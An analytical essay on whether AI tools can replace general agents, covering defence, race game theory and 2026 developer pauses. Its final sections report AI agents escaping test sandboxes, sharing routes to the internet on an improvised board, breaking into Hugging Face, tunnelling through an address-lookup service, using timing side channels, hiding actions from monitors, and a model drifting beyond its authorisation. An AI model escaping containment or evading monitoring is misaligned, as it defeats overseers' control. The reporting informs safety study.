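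A proof covers only what its specification mentions. In 2018, researchers showed that attackers could extract secrets from many processors by measuring how long operations took, and proofs about a program's ordinary behaviour did not rule this out. A proof also cannot stop an employee from telling a caller her password. And because attackers already have capable models, defenders have to respond to attacks during the years the rewriting takes.

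### Responding to an attack

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. A security team that noticed it within an hour would have had most of that time left to stop it. But the median was nearly two-thirds shorter than GPT-6 Astra's, and future models will probably be faster. An attacker who takes over another computer every five minutes would take over four during a 20-minute wait for a person's approval. At one every ten seconds, the attacker would take over 120 in the same time.

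Attackers can also run many attacks at once. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 companies would cost $168,000. Keeping a single analyst on duty day and night takes about five full-time employees, so each company would have to spend more on salaries than the attacker spent on all 1,000. Large banks already employ such teams, but a dentist's surgery can't afford one.

Narrow agents can do most of the urgent work. Security products already disconnect computers that start behaving strangely and block stolen accounts, and an analyst can reverse either step later. A mistake is dangerous if the computer runs a hospital ward, though, and an attacker might set off false alarms to make the hospital disconnect its own computers. The hospital could let the agent isolate office computers at once but require a person's approval before it disconnects anything patients depend on.

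A general agent could still attack by a route that the narrow program does not monitor. Tallinn raised this objection in 2011, and it applies better to responding to attacks than to finding flaws. An attacker might imitate an employee's voice on a call to the help desk, get a new password and log in normally. The network monitoring program would detect nothing unusual, and the person who took the call might have no reason to report it. A general agent used for defence, if it read every message and listened to every call, might connect the call to the login in seconds. People with separate tools could do the same, but more slowly.

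Nobody has published a test that settles how much this matters. AISI's simulations have had no human defenders, so they can't show whether a team with narrow agents would stop a general one. In April, AISI said it planned to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time response. A fair test of the premise would give the attacker a general agent, then compare the damage when a human team defends with the best narrow systems to the damage when the team has a general agent too.

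### Biological defence

Fast decisions matter much less in biology, because laboratory work and clinical trials take longer than most human decisions. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Removing every human decision from the design would have saved at most two days. Better tools could shorten some later stages, for example by predicting side effects or planning a factory, and a person could approve each step without adding much delay.

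Detection also suits narrow systems because it requires pattern recognition at large scale. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage and look for sequences spreading unusually fast, including ones from viruses nobody has seen before. Officials then have days to decide whether to order more tests or warn the public, though they could lose that time by waiting for certainty.

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to check each order against sequences from dangerous organisms, and have specialists examine suspicious orders. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that AI protein-design programs could alter the sequences of harmful proteins enough to get past some screening software. They worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. People using better narrow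 tools fixed most of a problem that narrow tools had created. But screening protects the public only if every supplier does it, because a buyer can look for one that does not.

Clean air, stockpiled masks and fast vaccine production work against a virus no matter who designed it, so defenders do not have to outthink an attacker in real time. This makes the case for relying on tools stronger in biology than in cyber security, although a failure in biology could also kill far more people.

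### Military systems

Some weapons arrive too fast for a person to direct the defence. A missile flying just above the sea at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If a ship first detects it 20 kilometres away, the crew has about 20 seconds before it hits. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can track and fire at such missiles automatically. These guns are agents in Karnofsky's sense, but they can only track and fire at incoming targets.

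More recent systems are similar. Some drones steer themselves during the last part of an attack, when jamming has cut them off from their operators. This requires good image recognition but no understanding of why the war is being fought. Autonomy in a narrow system can still go badly wrong. In 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A general agent might make fewer such mistakes because it could use more of the context, but if it failed, it could do far more than fire at one target.

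Generality would be more useful to a military headquarters, which has to consider intelligence, supplies, diplomacy and law together. A general agent could revise the whole campaign plan every minute. Commanders with tools could compare many more plans than they can now, but they would still need time to understand and choose one. In a fast enough war, they might lose to a side that let its agent act without waiting for human approval. Decisions about nuclear weapons are different, because a mistake could be worse than losing the war. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use them.

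A rival could also use general agents to invent better weapons. By Amdahl's law, its advantage would grow as AI became faster, because it would spend less time waiting for its engineers than a country with only tools would. The time needed to build and test weapons would reduce this advantage, and nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion. But over ten years, the country with only tools could fall far behind in conventional forces, however well it protected its computers. The fourth premise therefore looks weakest in a long military competition.

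### Speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed a broader programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralised and democratic. Societies would speed up the development of technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, such as secure software, air filtration and methods for checking claims online. He favoured defences that work without a central authority deciding who the good people are.

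The Foresight Institute's 2025 scenarios include one about tool AI and a second about d/acc. The two ideas fit together because most of the defences Buterin lists are tools or narrow systems, but neither idea requires the other. A country could build excellent air filters and general agents at the same time, and the filters would probably still make it safer. Buterin did not expect defence to be enough in every case. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if the danger became acute.

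In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought discuss which AI applications to speed up, including tools that help people forecast and reason, tools that help rivals negotiate agreements and check compliance, and tools aimed at particular dangers such as pandemics. They argue that a small group can speed up an application by collecting the right training data or building the surrounding software. When AI is improving quickly, having a tool even a few months earlier could mean having it before the danger it addresses arrives.

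Their argument supports building defensive tools but not withholding agents. Some of the work they want to accelerate, such as automated research into AI safety, might go faster with agents. Better tools for checking compliance would help the plan more directly, since a government that could verify a rival's restraint would have less to defend against.

### The dangers of tools themselves

A narrow tool can cause serious harm if someone misuses it. In 2022, researchers at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with their drug-design software, which normally avoids toxic molecules. They set it to search for toxic ones instead, and in less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. They did this without a general agent, though they made none of the molecules, and producing one would have required skills and materials that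 the software did not supply.

In another example, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a specialised model in 2025 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, which might lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. The developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the model's training data, because a similar model trained on them could be dangerous.

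A developer could keep such models private and let approved scientists use them. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful tools, because anyone who has a model's weights can probably remove its safeguards. He compares a capable tool to a loyal team of chemists, whom a criminal today would have to find, pay and persuade. But tighter restrictions also leave more of the benefits with the company or government that controls the tools.

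Tools also concentrate power less than general agents would, because people still have to act. A president trying to seize power illegally would need soldiers to follow orders and officials to process paperwork, and some might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to replace those people would remove this check. A narrow surveillance system can still weaken the check. If software can read every message and recognise every face in a crowd, a few loyal police officers may be enough to stop opponents from organising.

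Aguirre suggests public or non-profit development of AI, funds that give citizens a share in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. He doubts that releasing model weights would spread power much, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. Buterin's decentralised approach relies more on many people owning the technology. How much wide ownership conflicts with preventing misuse depends on the tool. A government can give everyone the design of a better air filter, because it doesn't help attackers. A model that designs viruses is much harder to share safely. A program that finds software flaws falls in between, since many defenders need it but should get it before attackers do.

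## Whether good tools remove the pressure to build agents

The plan's fifth premise is that good enough tools weaken both motives for building general agents, the hope of gain and the fear of falling behind a rival, until nobody has much reason to build them. But a tool that weakens one motive may not affect the other.

### Gain and fear in one calculation

A small model with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a leader's general agents would be worth 100 if they worked as intended, and its tools are worth T. Building agents causes a disaster with probability p, and the disaster is worth −100. The expected value of building is then

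100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

If no rival has agents, the leader gains by building them whenever 100 − 200p is more than T. With T at 80, building is worthwhile if p is below 10%. If better tools raise T to 95, building is worthwhile only if p is below 2.5%. A leader that put the risk at 5% would therefore build agents when T is 80 but not when it is 95.

Now suppose a rival already has general agents. Its companies undercut the leader's and its armed forces are harder to resist, so the leader's tools are worth only 40. Building agents is then the better choice for any p below 30%. With the same tools, the leader would accept three times as much risk for fear of falling behind a rival as it would for gain alone.

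| Leader's tools | Value if no rival has agents | Value if a rival has agents | Building for gain pays if p is below | Building out of fear pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 40 | 10% | 30% |
| More productive | 95 | 40 | 2.5% | 30% |
| More protective | 80 | 70 | 10% | 15% |

A program that designs better batteries might make a country much richer but leave it just as exposed to a rival's agents. Only tools that protect their owner reduce the fear of those agents, so the pressure to build agents depends largely on whether tools are enough for defence.

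A leader usually has to guess whether its rival will build agents. Leaving aside the rival's own accidents, if the leader puts the chance of this at r, building with ordinary tools is worthwhile when the risk p is below 10% + 20% × r. A 50% chance that the rival will build doubles the highest risk worth taking, from 10% to 20%.

The 30% figure assumes that the rival's agents are equally likely to cause a disaster whatever the leader does, so this risk cancels out when comparing the leader's choices. That would be wrong if the leader's decision to build made the rival hurry and take less care, or if the leader's agents could stop the rival's. The model also assumes that agents are worth 100 even when both sides have them. If they were worth only 70 in that case, fear would justify a risk of up to about 18%.

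The size of the disaster matters even more. A disaster ten times as bad, at −1,000, would lower the limits with ordinary tools to about 1.8% for gain and 5.5% for fear. Without strict liability, a company might treat the disaster as smaller than it is.

### What published models of races add

Suppose two equal rivals both have ordinary tools and put p at 8%. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. But if both build and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 15%, and each side can expect only about 69, compared with 80 if both had kept to tools. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, attributes the same structure to the usual argument that "they" will build it if "we" don't, but rejects the comparison.

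If both rivals put p at 20% instead, each prefers tools if the other keeps to tools, but builds agents if the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence has this form, because the race could lead to war or to a loss of control that neither side would survive. More productive tools can have the same effect as a higher risk. At a p of 8%, raising T from 80 to 95 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. This is the best support for the fifth premise, although the two sides still have to trust each other.

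In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for building alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think the temptation to build alone is small, but they do not measure it.

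They also describe a case in which a state would build a superintelligence out of fear alone. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, whether China loses control or dominates everyone else. A state that cares only about survival would build, however much it profits from tools. Tools could change the decision only by giving the United States a better than even chance of surviving a Chinese superintelligence, since that would bring the risk of waiting below 10%.

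Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study how much care competing teams take once they are all racing. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

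s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving e removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

Tools that made second place tolerable would lower e, so they could make a race less reckless. They can't prevent the race in this model, because no team has the option of not building.

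In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk at μ = 1 and e = 1 rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result may not count against Katzke and Futerman's proposal that states be able to check on each other, because their inspectors would find out whether a race is happening, while the teams in the model find out how close their rivals are in a race they have already joined. Real inspections would probably reveal some of both.

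*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing to make AI safe. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state wins. The result depends on C, the harm from losing control, relative to a benefit of 1 from winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. Between those limits, the outcome depends on trust. If the winner's advantage over the loser is only 70% as large, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Protective tools would therefore help here too, by making it less harmful to lose the race.

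Their model also includes an outcome that is bad for a plan that starts with the leader. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both states made the same choice, then for any C between about 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses because it has too much to lose from an accident, and the laggard races because it sees its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

Their paper, which Aguirre co-wrote, is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Its model also makes restraint more attractive than it would be under the plan, because a state that pauses in the model can still win the race, whereas a leader that withheld general agents would have given up that chance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

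### The claim that there is nothing to win

All these models assume that a successful builder gains something. Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that it would not. He was responding to a strategy that some of its supporters call the "entente", under which a group of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported them. He calls the race to build general AI a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that people are closer to building general AI than to controlling it. He repeated the point a month later in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), after a US congressional commission recommended a national project to build general AI first.

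If he is right, p is close to 1 and no sensible actor builds agents, however poor its tools are. The fear of falling behind also disappears, because a rival's agents would threaten everyone and copying them would not help.

Tegmark also claims that general AI would currently add little to what tools can deliver. But he defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, and his examples include self-driving cars. By this definition, a general agent would count as a tool once people learned to control it. He is therefore comparing controllable AI with uncontrollable AI, so his claim is less informative than it seems about the difference in value between tools and agents.

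Aguirre makes a more detailed case in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. He says people control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could not control a superintelligence, because trying to would put them in conflict with something faster and more strategic than themselves. In his earlier essay, he expects such systems to work hundreds of times faster than people. If a system worked even 100 times faster, a supervisor who slept for eight hours would miss work that would take a person more than a month without stopping.

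The newsletter Import AI quotes Aguirre's prediction that AI will "more and more absorb power". AI could do this without rebelling. Suppose a finance ministry lets an agent write the national budget because its budgets are better. After ten years, perhaps no official can write a budget or say what is wrong with the agent's, so the minister signs whatever it produces.

Even a builder that could keep control of a superintelligence might not benefit from it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and that the few people controlling a superintelligence could use it to overthrow their own government. If a state had an 80% chance of avoiding each of these dangers and an 80% chance of keeping control, and the chances were independent, its chance of succeeding at all three would be about 51%. Critics of the race also point out that spies might steal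 the system, which would make any lead brief.

The no-prize argument covers only superintelligence, while the plan withholds general agents of any strength. An agent no better than human experts might be controllable and very profitable for years before anyone built one that could not be controlled. The owner of the first agent would then have to decide whether to build a slightly better one, and then the next, and each step could look safe because the last one had been. Even if superintelligence would be no prize for whoever built it, companies could still profit from the weaker agents that came first, which are the ones they hope to sell.

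### The most optimistic builder decides

Most people who favour racing don't deny that a superhuman AI could take over. Tegmark says that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agree with him about this but predict that they will not lose control. In the two-motive model, their estimate of p is lower than his. Nobody can measure p, so neither side can easily change the other's mind.

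Disagreement about the risk is dangerous because it takes only one developer to build an agent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the "unilateralist's curse", under which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose the true risk is 20%, high enough that building an agent for gain is a mistake for anyone who has ordinary tools. If ten developers could each build an agent, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly putting the risk below 10%, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will build. With three developers, the chance is about 27%.

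Better tools help even here. If tools are worth 95, a developer builds only if it estimates the risk at below 2.5%. If each of the ten developers has a 2% chance of underestimating the risk that badly, the chance that at least one builds is about 18%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, but in practice they read the same research. That would make it less likely that at least one of them is wrong, but more likely that they all are. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 general AI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete with the leaders, though more could if training became cheaper.

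The first builder can also lead more cautious countries to build. Suppose one country puts p at 5% and another puts it at 20%, and both have ordinary tools. The first country builds agents for gain. The second would have been content with its tools, but they are worth only 40 to it now that its rival has agents, so it builds out of fear, even though its estimate of p hasn't changed. If its tools had been worth 70 against a rival's agents, it would not have built its own. Protective tools could therefore stop the race from spreading even when they couldn't stop the first builder.

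Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. In 2024, Aschenbrenner responded to the same danger by arguing that the United States should race, so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that the American government would choose to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration is interested in doing so.

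Businesspeople make a similar argument. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slower pace, Rediff asked Pankit Desai, who runs a cyber security company, whether they would slow down. He doubted they would, citing business pressure and the possibility that China would go ahead if the United States stopped.

### How good tools could bring agents closer

Coding assistants help AI researchers at least as much as they help other programmers. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding systems as already crucial to AI engineering. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers needs 1,000 researcher-years to turn its chatbot into a general agent. That would take ten years, but tools that tripled each researcher's output would cut it to a little over three. A leading laboratory could forbid its own staff to use its tools this way, but it would be much harder to forbid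 its customers, some of whom would be its rivals.

Tools also build up abilities that a future agent could use. This is known as the "planning overhang" argument, by analogy with a "hardware overhang", in which enough chips already exist for a new kind of AI to spread very quickly once it is invented. While developers hold back from building agents, their question-answering models become better at planning and forecasting. Whoever builds an agent can let it consult those models, so even the first agent may plan extremely well. People would then lose the chance to learn from the small mistakes of weaker agents.

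Raising a model's planning from poor to human level helps people little, since they can already plan that well, but it gives an agent an ability it lacked. Someone who thinks agents are inevitable might therefore prefer to speed up agents and slow down planning tools, so that agents arrive while they are still clumsy. This does not follow if withholding general agents can actually prevent them from being built. By late 2026, developers had also deployed plenty of imperfect agents, so people have already had some of the early lessons that an overhang would supposedly skip.

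The overhang is more troubling for trust between rivals. Suppose inspectors need three months to discover that a country is building a general agent. If building one takes two years, the country's rivals have time to respond. If good tools, spare chips and a scaffold cut the building time to two months, the agent will be running before inspectors discover it. Each side has to worry about this even while both are complying.

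Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary AI development and to have few links with the rest of the economy. That may be true of a giant, separate training run, but it is less likely if most of the future agent already exists as a commercial chatbot running in the same data centres as other AI tools. Katzke and Futerman accept that verification would become harder if developers could train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

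Narrow systems create less of an overhang than general tools. A protein predictor, for example, doesn't improve an agent's general planning, though an agent could still use it. General tools are worth more, so they do more to weaken the motive to build agents for gain, but they also make an agent easier to build.

Profits from tools add to the pressure to build agents because they can pay for the work. A company that earns $5 billion a year from a chatbot could pay for a $20 billion agent project in four years, and investors might lend it the money sooner. According to Roussel and colleagues, the race model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for profits earned during the race. Aguirre describes the potential reward as a significant share of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, which companies could capture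 by replacing human workers. A cap on computing would limit what a company could do with its profits from tools.

### How good tools could make restraint easier

A leader could directly weaken a rival's motives to build an agent by sharing its own tools. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity between teams. In the two-motive model, a rival whose own tools are worth 60 would build an agent for gain at any risk below 20%. Giving it the leader's tools, worth 80, lowers that limit to 10%.

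Sharing works best for tools that protect the recipient without threatening the giver. The leader loses almost nothing by repairing the software in a rival's hospitals or helping the rival design a vaccine. Sharing a general coding assistant is riskier because it also speeds up the rival's work on agents.

The rest of the leader's policy can undo the benefit. The entente would also offer to share the benefits of AI, but pairs this "carrot" with the "stick" of military superiority. Katzke and Futerman think such talk gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security, and in the two-motive model, fear is the stronger motive. A rival may also hesitate to depend on tools that the leader could switch off, much as drug companies helped fund OpenFold to avoid depending on Google. Giving away the model's weights would remove this dependence, but the leader could then no longer control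 misuse.

A leading country that prospered from tool AI would also show other countries that they could withhold general agents and still prosper. Tegmark points out that governments regulate drugs and aircraft for their own benefit, not as a favour to other nations, and he expects them to adopt AI safety standards for the same reason. Under those standards, companies could sell general agents once they had proved them controllable, which would give them a commercial reason to study control.

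Some customers may be content without general agents. Arun Ramchandran, the head of the software company QBurst, told Rediff that most businesses should use cheaper, less capable models and agents for now. But even if tools satisfy customers and make money, general agents could be at least as profitable. Another company might see a leader making good money from tools while nobody sold general agents, and decide to sell them itself.

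Public opposition could make building general agents less attractive. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If lost votes and customers made building worth 10 less in the two-motive model, the limits with ordinary tools would fall from 10% to 5% for gain and from 30% to 25% for fear. Public opposition is one of the few influences that weaken both motives. Tools might help sustain it, because a politician who opposed general agents could still promise voters new medicines. The effect would be weaker in countries where voters cannot remove the government, and opinion could change quickly if a rival announced that it had a powerful agent.

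Roussel and colleagues think governments are also taking the danger more seriously. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the institutes that several countries set up to test models. But official concern can fall too. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues quote his more recent claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues themselves note that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that harm the country in the long run.

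### China's bet on applied AI

China may suggest that a country can compete by using AI widely instead of racing to build the most powerful system. In August 2025, its central government published the "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. This approach has some theoretical support. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain more from spreading general AI through its economy than from inventing it first, and that several superhuman narrow systems could plausibly bring similar economic benefits.

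Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Technology companies, which have an interest in the lobbying, do much of it. If he is right, part of the American fear of falling behind is poorly founded, and better information could reduce it without better tools. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel forced to race if the United States acts as though a race is under way.

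China is still not an example of withholding general agents. The AI Plus policy sets a target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described general AI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cited Alibaba's roadmap in arguing against a moratorium. The Chinese government could stop such projects but has not, so its emphasis on applications does not mean that it has ruled out general agents.

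A shortage of advanced chips, rather than restraint, could also explain China's position. American export controls have limited its supply, although the United States has since loosened them, and a country short of chips has good reason to concentrate on using the models it can run. A government that turned down general agents when it had the means to build them would be much better evidence. China's experience so far suggests that a country can get a lot of value from AI without leading the field, but it can't show what would happen to a country that kept only tools after a rival's agents had begun to transform its economy and armed forces.

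## What leading developers have withheld in practice

No government has yet turned down general agents that it could have built, but in 2026 several AI companies held back systems that they had built or were about to build. A company can do this by not releasing a system, not connecting it to the internet or not building it. If a developer keeps an agent that could run a firm's finances for internal use, customers cannot use it but the developer's staff can. If the developer runs the agent on a computer with no internet connection, it cannot reach a bank, though somebody could connect it later. Only a developer that never builds the agent has withheld it in the plan's sense.

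The table lists the main cases. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards when it succeeds.

| Case | What the company held back | What continued | Main reason given | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI's plan, since November 2025 | Unlimited autonomy, as an aim | Sale of agents built on general models | People should stay in control | A stated aim |
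| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public access | Use by selected organisations | Its skill at finding software flaws | Not releasing |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Not building, for some weeks |
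| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September | Advanced cyber abilities, except for approved users | Sale of the rest of the model | Critical cyber abilities | Not releasing one ability |
| OpenAI's autumn pause, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Sale and launch of products | An agent in training reached the internet | Not building or connecting, for 11 days |
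| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol and an always-on agent | Failures in alignment tests | Not releasing |
| OpenAI's offline training, since 1 October | Live internet access during training | Training of agents on stored web pages | Safeguards not yet good enough | Not connecting |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, October | The model | Publication of 722 manuscripts | Doubts about safety, according to unnamed sources | Not releasing |
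| Anthropic's new frontier models, 2026 | Pretraining, for six weeks | Sale of existing models | More time for security | Not building, for six weeks |

### The break-in and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in an isolated test environment. The models escaped through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the main driver was a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),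 so keeping that model private did not protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI had a warning before the break-in. The agents had improvised a message board, where they told one another how to reach the internet. OpenAI says their activity had caused an outage in a shared software service by 4 July. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and OpenAI resumed the tests. The break-in began a week after the outage.

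OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared on 18 August. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

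OpenAI says these changes caused great cost and delay. Some of the cost is permanent, because its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more work with its models for the same money.

A less dramatic escape followed on 20 September, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent then discovered that the service for looking up web addresses was forwarding queries to the internet, and used it to question a public chatbot. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person soon began a review, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

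OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause has ended, and the company resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

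OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. If freely downloadable models trail the leaders by four to six months, as Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimates, the pauses equalled between a seventh and a fifth of that lead. OpenAI may have lost a smaller share, because much of its other work continued, or a larger one, because its closest rivals are much less than four months behind. Even so, it stopped some of its most important work twice in one summer and autumn without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a company facing fierce competition can evidently still show some restraint.

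But OpenAI used the time to improve its containment of agents, then resumed training them. The one exception is the model that reached the chatbot, which Diario TI says OpenAI will not train any further.

### How hard it is to keep an agent disconnected

Since October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. The models still learn to be agents by practising in an "offline world" of stored web pages, because many of them are meant to power agents that browse and use apps for their owners, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

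Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to break out of copies of its systems. They found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard. Some agents escaped their virtual machines, simulated computers meant to isolate them from the real ones, and others sent signals by changing how long a processor took to load data. OpenAI fixed what they found. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

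Staff need some connections to run and monitor the experiments, so an agent can be only partly disconnected, and more capable agents are better at finding the connections that remain. A chatbot without a scaffold is much easier to contain because nothing carries out the commands it writes, so it cannot probe a network.

The isolation also ends after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and release to customers. IT之家 reports that during internal use, employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. An unreleased model may have wider access to OpenAI's systems than a released one.

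### The shelved model and the agent launched that week

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it at the end of September, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Taken alone, this looks like a leading developer giving up a profitable general model for safety.

OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra is less impressive given its other decisions that week. One day later, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Sol scored one point below the existing GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general ability and cost a fifth as much to use. OpenAI also launched Dots, an always-on agent based on Astra, for customers on its Pro plan. Both launches came in the last days of the training pause, which applied to systems in development, whose safety OpenAI could not yet vouch for, and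 did not restrict its sale of agents.

OpenAI also filled the gap in its product line quickly, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, including to people who pay $20 a month. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the model highly intelligent but "pretty misaligned", and says it often drifts beyond what its user asked for. A similar fault kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. His verdict rests on his own use and other people's reactions, so it does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard, but it raises the question of how much OpenAI fixed in the extra weeks.

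### Models that only some people may use fully

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had anything as good. The restriction suited that purpose, but it was needed only until other models caught up.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. According to a report on the *OpenAI tightens controls* page of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in its safety rules. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of approved users can use the model's full abilities.

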